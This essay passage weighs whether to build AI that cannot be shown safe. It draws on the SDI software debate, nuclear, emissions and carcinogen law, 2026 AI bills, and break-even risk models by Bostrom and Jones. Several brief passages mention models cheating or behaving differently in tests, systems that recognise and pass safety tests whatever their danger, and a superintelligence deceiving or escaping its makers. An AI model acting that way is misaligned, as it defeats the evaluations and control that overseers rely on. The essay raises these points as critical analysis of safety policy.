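Parnas also considered techniques that might rescue the project. Better software engineering reduces errors without eliminating them, and works best for people who have built something similar before, which nobody had. The artificial intelligence of the time often relied on rules of thumb copied from human experts, and he trusted such programs even less than ordinary ones because nobody could tell when they would fail. Mathematicians could prove small programs correct, but the ones he had seen were well under 500 lines long. Much longer programs have since been proved correct, including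 the seL4 kernel, which is more than ten times that length. He also objected that nobody had a trustworthy specification of what the shield should do, so there was nothing to prove the program against. That objection has held up better. He concluded that the shield's builders would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that they had succeeded, and he did not expect 20 more years of research to change his mind.

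In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), Parnas explained why he thought it worse to build a missile shield the country could not trust than to build none. The country would still need its own missiles to deter an attack, so it would have paid for the shield without getting what Reagan wanted. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he added that work on the shield would provoke the other side into building more nuclear weapons.

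The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that other scientists thought Parnas had been too quick to judge a concept that was not fully developed, and said that the panel existed to solve such problems. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected in the note *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. McCarthy was right, but Parnas had complained that nobody had the specification or the realistic tests, not that such a law existed.

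The rest of the panel carried on, and that December the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that engineers could develop the necessary computers and software within several years. The panel conceded to Parnas that errors in the software were to be expected and that a full-scale test was impossible. It also rejected the designs that contractors had shown it, because these needed excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test properly. The contractors had designed the weapons and sensors first and left the software until last because it was less than 5% of the cost.

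The group wanted a design in which the software would have less to do. The contractors' designs relied on close coordination between all the parts. In the group's version, small clusters of satellites would fight largely on their own, using information from elsewhere when they could get it. The members had found that tight coordination, which stops two satellites from shooting at the same missile, improved performance by only about 20%, so they were willing to give most of it up. Engineers could then test the system in pieces. The group pointed out that the United States had never test-fired its whole nuclear arsenal either, but one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of such missiles to hit their targets in a war.

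The comparison works only if the clusters fail as independently as the missiles do. A decoy that fools one cluster may well fool the rest, especially if they all run copies of the same program.

The group also lowered the goal. Its members did not expect the early versions to be close to perfect, and thought they would be useful mainly for making Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A country can rely on a shield for that purpose with much less trust in it than it would need to give up its missiles. Two of the members, Cohen and Seitz (1986), insisted in *Star Wars Software* that their report covered technical and management questions and that national policy was not their job. But whether a partial shield is worth having is a policy question, and the answer determines how good the software has to be.

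Parnas and Charles Seitz debated the matter publicly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) describes a course module about the debate and summarises Parnas's position as "We can't test it" and Seitz's reply as "We can build it". Bowyer judges that Parnas's technical argument is essentially correct and that Seitz did not refute it, but says this does not settle whether the country should have tried. Some of Reagan's supporters credit the programme with helping to break the Soviet Union, which strained to respond to it. In 2001 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, argued that even a missile defence that worked badly would make an enemy hesitate. These versions of the critic's argument give a reason to build.

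In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the United States Congress, reviewed the dispute with Parnas and Seitz among its advisers. *SDI* (1988) found a significant probability that the shield would fail catastrophically, losing at least 90% of its expected performance, the first time it was used in a war. The missile-defence office replied that the problems were manageable and that the country had deployed other weapons, including the Minuteman missile, without complete testing. The agency's analysts accepted that the reduced coordination in the Eastport design might make the software more dependable, but nobody could say by how much. They also warned that each part might need to be more complicated to make up for the information it no longer received.

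Some software developers told the agency that the project was worth attempting, as long as its sponsors were ready to abandon it if nobody could show that the system was trustworthy. They wanted engineers to begin with the parts they understood best, build in phases and test realistically at every stage. The government would have to keep its other options open in case the attempt failed, which could be expensive, and be willing to stop after spending the money. Parnas's experience suggests that stopping is difficult. In the 1987 interview he described scientists who told him the programme was good for their laboratories, even though they knew the shield Reagan had promised was not real.

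Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that nobody ever built the shield, so no war showed who was right. Parnas had one advantage over people who now want to stop AI. Missing the standard removed the main reason for building the shield, because a shield that nobody trusts cannot do the job Reagan wanted. An AI system that nobody can show to be safe may still write excellent software and earn billions of dollars, so the case against building it has to rest on the harm it might do, and that possible harm has to outweigh benefits people can already see.

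### When safety work makes the fall worse

A developer might follow those software developers' advice and build in stages, improving the safety measures along the way. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that imperfect safety measures can make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip and take her higher but will not prevent the fall. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from much higher could kill her.

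Applied to AI, the argument assumes that a serious safety failure will happen, that the result will be worse the more powerful the system is when it first fails, and that safety measures postpone the first failure until the system is more powerful. Suppose an AI system without safety measures would cause its first disaster when it could kill 20,000 people, and safety work would delay the disaster until it could kill 20 million. On these assumptions, nobody should provide the safety measures, because nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

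The argument does not apply to safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make it more dangerous. The argument also allows for uncertainty. Spikes or pillows on the ground may make a particular low fall worse than a particular high one, but the higher fall only needs to be worse on average.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimistic reply that failure isn't certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible people, who write the rules and operate the off switches, and that it gets disproportionately harder to improve as it approaches perfection, like hitting a smaller and smaller bullseye, whereas causing damage doesn't require such precision. They add that if AI helps with safety, so that safety and danger stay roughly level, danger will still sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later that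 happens, the worse it will be.

Others propose limiting the damage after an AI system causes harm. The paper accepts ordinary measures, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system releases, but doubts that anybody could contain the largest disasters, because they are easier to cause than to undo. It concedes that some safeguards might be a good idea even if they let developers go further, as handles fixed to a rock would let a climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she fell.

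A third group considers what happens after the first fall. A bad accident might teach people more than a mild one, or the benefits along the way might be worth the eventual disaster. The authors find the second possibility too speculative to gamble on. They answer the first by arguing that if using chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. They admit they have no conclusive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would end all climbing for good.

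The most damaging reply is that a small early disaster may not prevent the large one. In the authors' own example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but you should obviously still save it. Likewise, if 20,000 deaths would not stop AI development, the 20 million would die later anyway, and safety work would at least have saved the 20,000. The authors respond that the final disaster may not be inevitable, that an early accident might prompt precautions, and that AI which seems safe attracts money and so arrives sooner. They agree that weighing these effects is complicated.

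The kind of safety work a developer does also matters. Work that makes a system reliable enough to sell helps the developer continue, but work that uncovers a dangerous flaw before release may lead it to stop.

The argument also needs more than an unmet standard. If nobody can give assurance, nobody can rule out a disaster, but that doesn't make a disaster certain. If the chalk gave the climber a good chance of reaching the top, handing it over would be a gamble rather than an obvious mistake.

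Someone who thinks disaster is close to certain would be strange to reject safety measures but keep building when they could still stop. Cappelen and colleagues mention not developing very powerful AI only as a reply that others might explore, and a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible policy. Yet their premises support not building more strongly than building without safety measures, as long as developers can stop.

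## How law has treated safety standards that industry could not meet

Governments have often written safety rules that no company could meet at the time. Sometimes the public went without the technology, sometimes engineers found a way to comply, and sometimes lawmakers or judges loosened the rule.

### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 the German authorities issued the first building permit for a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It was a fast breeder, which makes plutonium fuel as it runs, and its coolant was liquid sodium, which burns in air. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed the authorities to license a plant only if its operator took every precaution necessary in the light of current science and technology. A state appeal court thought that parliament should have set more concrete rules for breeders, and sent the question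 to the country's highest court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act and compared its wording with two weaker phrases in German safety law. A rule that refers to "generally recognised technical rules" requires only what most working engineers accept, so it lags behind new technology. "State of the art" drops the need for general acceptance. The Atomic Energy Act goes further by referring to scientific knowledge. Operators must take the precautions that are necessary according to the latest science, and if engineers cannot yet build them, the authorities must refuse the licence.

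Supporters of a halt to AI make the same inference, but the judgment also contains a strong point for their critics. The judges wrote that demanding absolute certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any licence for technology. After the operator has taken every necessary precaution, some uncertainty remains that nobody can remove. Lawyers call this the residual risk, and all citizens have to bear it. The acceptable probability of an accident has to fall as the possible harm grows, but the court named no figure and left the assessment to the executive. Marburger (1981) describes the same sliding scale in German law on public danger, where even a remote possibility of harm can be enough in exceptional cases.

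Under the Kalkar test, a great deal depends on whether a gap in safety is a missing precaution or a residual risk. If scientists know that a sodium fire could break through the reactor building, and no known wall would hold it, the authorities must refuse the licence. But if a neighbour fears a reaction that nobody has observed and no theory predicts, the neighbour has to accept that risk. Misaligned AI lies somewhere in between. Researchers have watched models cheat and behave differently in tests, so there is more evidence for this danger than for the one the neighbour fears. But they don't agree on which precautions would be enough, and the Kalkar test works best when scientists know what is necessary.

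The Kalkar reactor was finished in 1985 but never ran. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, the governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, so the operators could not get an operating licence, and the project ended in March 1991 for political reasons. Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case* says that the plant had met every licensing requirement before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The state then wanted to review its safety again, but the federal government ordered it not to commission new studies. The Constitutional Court sided with the federal government in 1990, but the reactor still didn't get its licence. No court ever found that the reactor lacked a necessary precaution, so its closure is weak evidence that authorities will enforce the rule of 1978.

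Mülheim-Kärlich, another German reactor, is a better example of a plant closed for lack of evidence. The builders had moved the reactor building because of a geological fault, and the authorities had not properly reassessed the earthquake risk. In 1988 the Federal Administrative Court struck down the first building permit. The reactor had run for about 13 months and never restarted.

### Exhaust limits and the catalytic converter

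In 1970 the United States Congress required car makers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. No manufacturer knew how to do this in a car it could sell. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the law could stop car production altogether. Makers that violated the law faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost.

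The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed carmakers a one-year delay in meeting its emissions limits if the technology was not available. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to grant the delay in 1972, and the manufacturers sued. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court ordered the agency to reconsider. Judge Harold Leventhal compared the two possible mistakes. If the EPA wrongly granted the delay, the air would be slightly dirtier for a while. If it wrongly refused, a major manufacturer might have to stop production, and many people would lose their jobs. He thought Congress was willing to accept fewer models and a smaller choice of engines, but not a shortage of new cars.

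The EPA then granted the year's delay but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. General Motors fitted catalytic converters to most of its 1975 cars. In a converter, metals such as platinum help turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the exhaust into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the metals, so the EPA required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. Later converters also broke down nitrogen oxides, with the help of a sensor that kept the mixture of air and fuel within a narrow range.

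Officials and Congress postponed the full limits several more times. In 1977, when the manufacturers were about to build new models that would have broken the law, Congress postponed them again.

| Pollutant | Model year in the 1970 law | Model year when the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981 for most cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | A weaker limit in 1981, the original one from 1994 |

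Congress got most of what it had asked for, five or six years late. The delay was tolerable because exhaust fumes do their damage gradually, and a cleaner car in 1981 was still worth having. In the meantime, though, Americans drove millions of cars that missed the standard. If alignment has to work on the first critical try, nobody can apply this method to a superintelligence, because it lets people use the unsafe product while engineers improve it.

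Congress took a similar approach to power stations. Under the same law, Missouri wrote a plan to limit sulphur dioxide, and the EPA approved it. Union Electric, which supplied electricity to St Louis, obtained temporary exemptions for its coal-fired plants. While it was trying to extend the exemptions, the EPA notified it that the plants were violating the plan. The company went to court and argued that economic and technical difficulties had made compliance impossible.

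The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Union Electric in 1976. The judges reasoned that because the EPA could not reject a state's plan as infeasible, a court could not overturn one on that ground either. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) quotes the Court as calling such claims "wholly foreign" to the criteria for approving a plan. The opinion also drew on a Senate committee's view that existing polluters should "meet the standard of the law or be closed down".

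Even under the ruling, Union Electric could ask the state for a new exemption or a revised plan, and officials could consider feasibility when they set a timetable for compliance. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the ruling but worried in a separate opinion that cutting off a city's electricity could harm public health more than the pollution did. Union Electric's plants kept running for decades. The ruling established that a rule can be legally valid even if a company cannot meet it, but it did not establish that officials would shut down companies that broke such a rule.

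### Cancer rules that proved too strict

In 1958 Congress added the Delaney Clause to American food law. Under it, no food additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. The clause set no minimum dose. As their instruments improved, chemists found traces of more and more substances in food that was no more dangerous than before.

In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to allow a dye, Orange No. 17, which it estimated to carry a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the Delaney Clause for dyes allowed no exception, however small the risk. Another court reached the same conclusion in 1992 about pesticide residues in processed food, which the law treated as additives.

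The clause could also keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while farmers went on using an older and more harmful one. In 1996 Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause. Regulators then had to find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", counting all of a person's exposure to the pesticide, and usually had to add a tenfold margin of safety for children. The change relaxed the rule on cancer but tightened it on other harms. The clause still covers other additives, and in 2025 the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3.

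The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1980, over benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The agency responsible for workplace safety could not identify a safe level of exposure. Its policy for such chemicals was to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet, so it cut the benzene limit from ten parts per million in air to one. Oil companies and other businesses challenged the new limit.

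Five of the nine judges rejected the new limit, though not all for the same reason. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of them, said that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk but few people call them unsafe. Before tightening the limit, the agency had to show that the old one left a significant risk. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from petrol vapour might well be. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who had written the Union Electric opinion, dissented. He objected that the judges were asking for evidence that science could not yet supply, and that workers would bear the danger in the meantime.

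The agency then did the calculation, and in 1987 it estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, compared with about ten at one part per million. It set the limit at one part per million, as it had tried to do nine years earlier.

### Why the outcomes differed

Lawmakers seem to hold a standard more firmly when people do not yet depend on the product or can easily replace it. The wording of the rules explains little, because the most absolute of them sometimes gave way fastest. The FDA banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, and dieters switched to saccharin. When studies in 1977 linked saccharin to cancer in rats as well, no other artificial sweetener was left on the American market. Congress blocked the proposed ban within the year and required a warning label instead. Similarly, officials could refuse one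 reactor at Kalkar because other power stations supplied electricity, but nobody was going to close the whole car industry.

Cars also improved because engineers had a numerical target. They could measure a car's exhaust on a test bench and see how far it was from the limit. Food companies had no comparable way to reach zero risk. An AI developer required to reach some level of alignment would have no agreed way to measure it, so a deadline might produce models that do well on whatever test the regulator picked.

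The outcome also depended on who had the burden of proof. At Kalkar, the operator would have lost its licence if it could not show it had taken a necessary precaution. In the benzene case, the agency had to prove the danger, so workers remained exposed for seven more years. If nobody can show whether a model is safe or dangerous, a licensing rule would block it, but a rule that requires the government to prove harm would allow it.

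### From assurance to care in California

California state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The test in an early 2024 version was whether a developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had hazardous capabilities. Wiener later changed this to "reasonable assurance" that the model would not create an unreasonable risk of disaster. In August, after AI companies objected, he changed it again to "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk.

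Assurance concerns the evidence a developer has, while care concerns how the developer behaves. A surgeon can take reasonable care and still lose the patient. Similarly, a developer who used the best available methods could claim to have taken reasonable care even if those methods could not show that the model was safe.

Courts do not always excuse a company because the rest of its industry lacked the same safeguard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tug company liable for cargo that sank in a storm, because its tugs lacked working radios that would have warned them. Most tugs had no radio, but the judge said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Those owners could have bought radios. If no developer has the safeguard, a judge would have to find that a careful developer would not have released the model at all. SB 1047 left room for such a finding,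 since its final version still prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* says many people saw the veto as a way to protect OpenAI. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but does not specify how safe a model has to be. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says American states and others were converging on published frameworks.

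### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to the Kalkar rule. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic (society-scale) risks to be acceptable. Otherwise, they must first reduce the risks, which can mean adding safeguards, restricting access, holding the model back or withdrawing it from the market.

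But the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, with a margin for uncertainty, whereas in Germany the licensing authority made that judgment. A company that cannot meet its criteria might therefore be tempted to change them. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act still requires companies that don't sign to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it allows the European Commission to restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

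### The American bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before the United States Congress, all of which would let the government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer with no evidence of safety would presumably have to wait, as at Kalkar, although the result would depend on how much evidence the regulator demanded. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government would have to do more of the work of deciding that a particular model is too dangerous.

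The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Rules about public release don't cover the danger from internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem, but the power to order emergency halts would begin almost immediately.

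The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the federal and Californian proposals for leaving the triggers for such powers undefined. Even a clear trigger would not enforce an unmet safety standard, because it requires some sign of danger, which a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may not give.

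The definition of harm can narrow these powers further. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, covered only "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A danger that nobody can measure may be hard to call foreseeable. Anthropic's draft bill would allow blocking only above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

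The government can already hold back a release without any of these laws. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first limited access to its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released them widely after the administration approved. An arrangement like that has no public standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model met one.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package, introduced on 7 December, that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium would stop that work without anyone first having to show that a particular system was dangerous.

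## How much risk would justify building: the break-even calculation

Laws that let officials block a dangerous model leave open how much danger is too much. One way to answer is to derive the safety standard from the stakes. A developer should build only if the probability of catastrophe, p, times the loss it would cause, L, is smaller than the benefit, B:

p × L < B

The break-even probability is therefore B / L. Suppose a chemical plant would be worth £10 million to a town and an explosion would cost it £1 billion. The town should accept the plant only if the chance of an explosion is below 1%. A bigger possible loss lowers the acceptable risk, as on the German judges' sliding scale, but a bigger benefit raises it.

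That rule compares building with never building. Most people who want to stop AI want to wait, so they need to compare building now with building later. Waiting pays if:

(p now − p later) × L > benefit forgone by waiting

The two rules can conflict. A plant with a 0.5% chance of exploding passes the first rule. But if a month's work on a valve would cut the chance to 0.1%, waiting is worth £4 million to the town, which loses only a month's use of the plant. Even a high risk, though, is no reason to wait if nothing will reduce it in the meantime.

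### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose an AI built today would prevent all of those deaths. This is the most generous possible assumption about lives, since a real system would need time to find cures and deliver them. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of at most 0.73% of the people now living, compared with 100% in a catastrophe that killed everyone. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.73 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.2%.

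The threshold falls to 0.07 points if AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths. Counting years of life instead of deaths also lowers it, because most people who die in a given year are old. If they would otherwise have lived 15 more years, and the average person has 40 left, the threshold is about 0.27 points.

Very long lives would barely change the threshold. If AI let everyone live for another thousand years, a person who died during the delay would miss all of them, but so would a person whom the AI killed. The extra years increase both sides of the comparison, so the threshold stays near 0.7 points. Better lives would raise it. If AI made life twice as good for people with 40 years left, everyone would lose one of those better years for each year of waiting, which adds up to 1.25 points.

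Counting future generations, by contrast, strongly favors delay. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent roughly estimated that the Earth's destruction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives if humanity could otherwise last another billion years at about today's numbers. The 60 million deaths that a year's delay might cause are less than a billionth of that, so cutting the risk by even one in a billion would save more lives, on average, than the delay would take.

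But someone who cares mainly about the distant future should also count the risk that humanity goes extinct from other causes while it waits, as Binder (2021) does in *A simple model of AI deployment risk*. If nuclear war and engineered diseases together pose a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction each year, and AI would remove that risk, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the AI risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points. If the only other danger is a giant asteroid, at perhaps one in 100 million a year, nearly any progress on safety is worth waiting for. Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

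### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today, although he helped make extinction from AI a subject of serious research and his earlier work stressed the value of future generations. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, arguing that everyone now living will die anyway without superintelligence.

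He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means about 1,400 more years on average. Launching immediately at risk p is better than never launching if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

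Under this rule, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Bostrom notes in a footnote that p can stand for the expected share of the population killed. Some people who would consider the first option would surely call the second mass murder, which suggests that they care about more than their own expected years of life.

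Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk by a steady proportion each year, while people go on dying. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the yearly death rate after it, and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If the risk is already below that level, waiting loses more life than it saves.

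| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

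Long waits are best when the risk starts high and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is fast, the work is soon done, and if it achieves nothing, there is no point in waiting for it.

Bostrom's death rate makes these waits too short. A constant death rate that leaves people an average of 40 years to live means that 2.5% of them die each year. That would be about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting, but the real figure is 60 million because most people now alive are fairly young. With a death rate of 0.73%, the same formula turns the wait of eight months (20% risk, falling by a tenth each year) into nearly 12 years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people now living will rise as they age, but it is still years rather than months.

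Changing other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait. In that same case, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 2.6 years instead of eight months if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If life after AI is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch now. If people are also moderately averse to risk, the best wait is 1.1 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the year after that, and more slowly from then on. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then usually to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

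This plan works only if developers can keep the system harmless while they study it. A superintelligence that could deceive its makers or escape from them would be dangerous before launch, and the pause would come too late. Bostrom's treatment of safety tests has a similar weakness. He assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, but a system that recognises the tests could pass them all, however dangerous it is. Under his assumption, tests in one scenario lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

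Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or let hardware improve so much that progress resumes in a dangerous leap. He also worries that a pause might never end. He notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

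The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom cannot escape responsibility for a reckless conclusion by saying he has postponed the analysis of future generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, or even 1%, for the prospect of living to a thousand. Bostrom never mentions consent, and Haggstrom thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people before taking such a step. The objection about consent would stand even if all of Bostrom's numbers were right, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that will probably succeed.

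### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his simple model, AI raises living standards by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity.

Comparing AI's risk with its benefits requires putting a dollar value on life. American estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. Growth from AI adds 10%, so using it is worthwhile. As people get richer, they put a higher value on staying alive, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then cancels the gain.

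How long people should keep using AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. Economists measure this with a number often called gamma. With a gamma of 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing whether they are rich or poor. With a gamma of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so there is a limit to how much wealth can improve life. Jones finds that people with a gamma of 1 should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. People with a gamma of 2 should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

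Doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the answer from running the system for 40 years to never starting it, because the expected loss is then equivalent to 12% of consumption and the gain is only 10%. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

In a richer model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt AI, and they then enjoy the benefits for good. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking:

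| Gamma | Incomes grow 10% a year | Unlimited wealth immediately | Incomes grow 10% a year and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a gamma of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. But a second century of life would justify a risk of more than 25%, because it gives people more of what extinction would take away.

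Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI only makes people richer, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. If AI brings unlimited wealth but no extra years, the limit for a gamma of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more that people care about. If the death rate halves as well, the limit rises from 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the enormous future with AI outweighs the smaller one without it. The effect is milder if the number of births is fixed instead. Doubling the length of life would then eventually double the population, and someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that.

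Jones leaves out safety research, which could make it better to wait. His model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the limits on acceptable risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) added pauses and safety progress to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses, and said that with the code corrected, pauses were worthwhile for some input values.

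Economists have also asked what people should pay to remove the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that with a gamma of 1, a planner acting for everyone's benefit should give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At higher values of gamma, the planner would either give up almost all consumption or prefer not to build. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value Americans put on their own lives to conclude that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person. In most of the cases he tries, this justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations.

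All these calculations assume a single decision-maker. Two rival companies could each agree that the risk exceeds the break-even level and still race to build. If a rival's system would endanger a company as much as its own would, the company faces the danger whether or not it builds, so only the prize affects its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that in such a race the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect. A break-even limit therefore works only if someone can enforce it on every developer.

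### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit on the risk of destroying the world comes from the project that built the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a few fellow physicists at Berkeley whether the heat of such a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might make their neighbours fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked through the physics and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", he told Horgan in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

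In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind, although 7,000 expected deaths might seem acceptable to end a world war.

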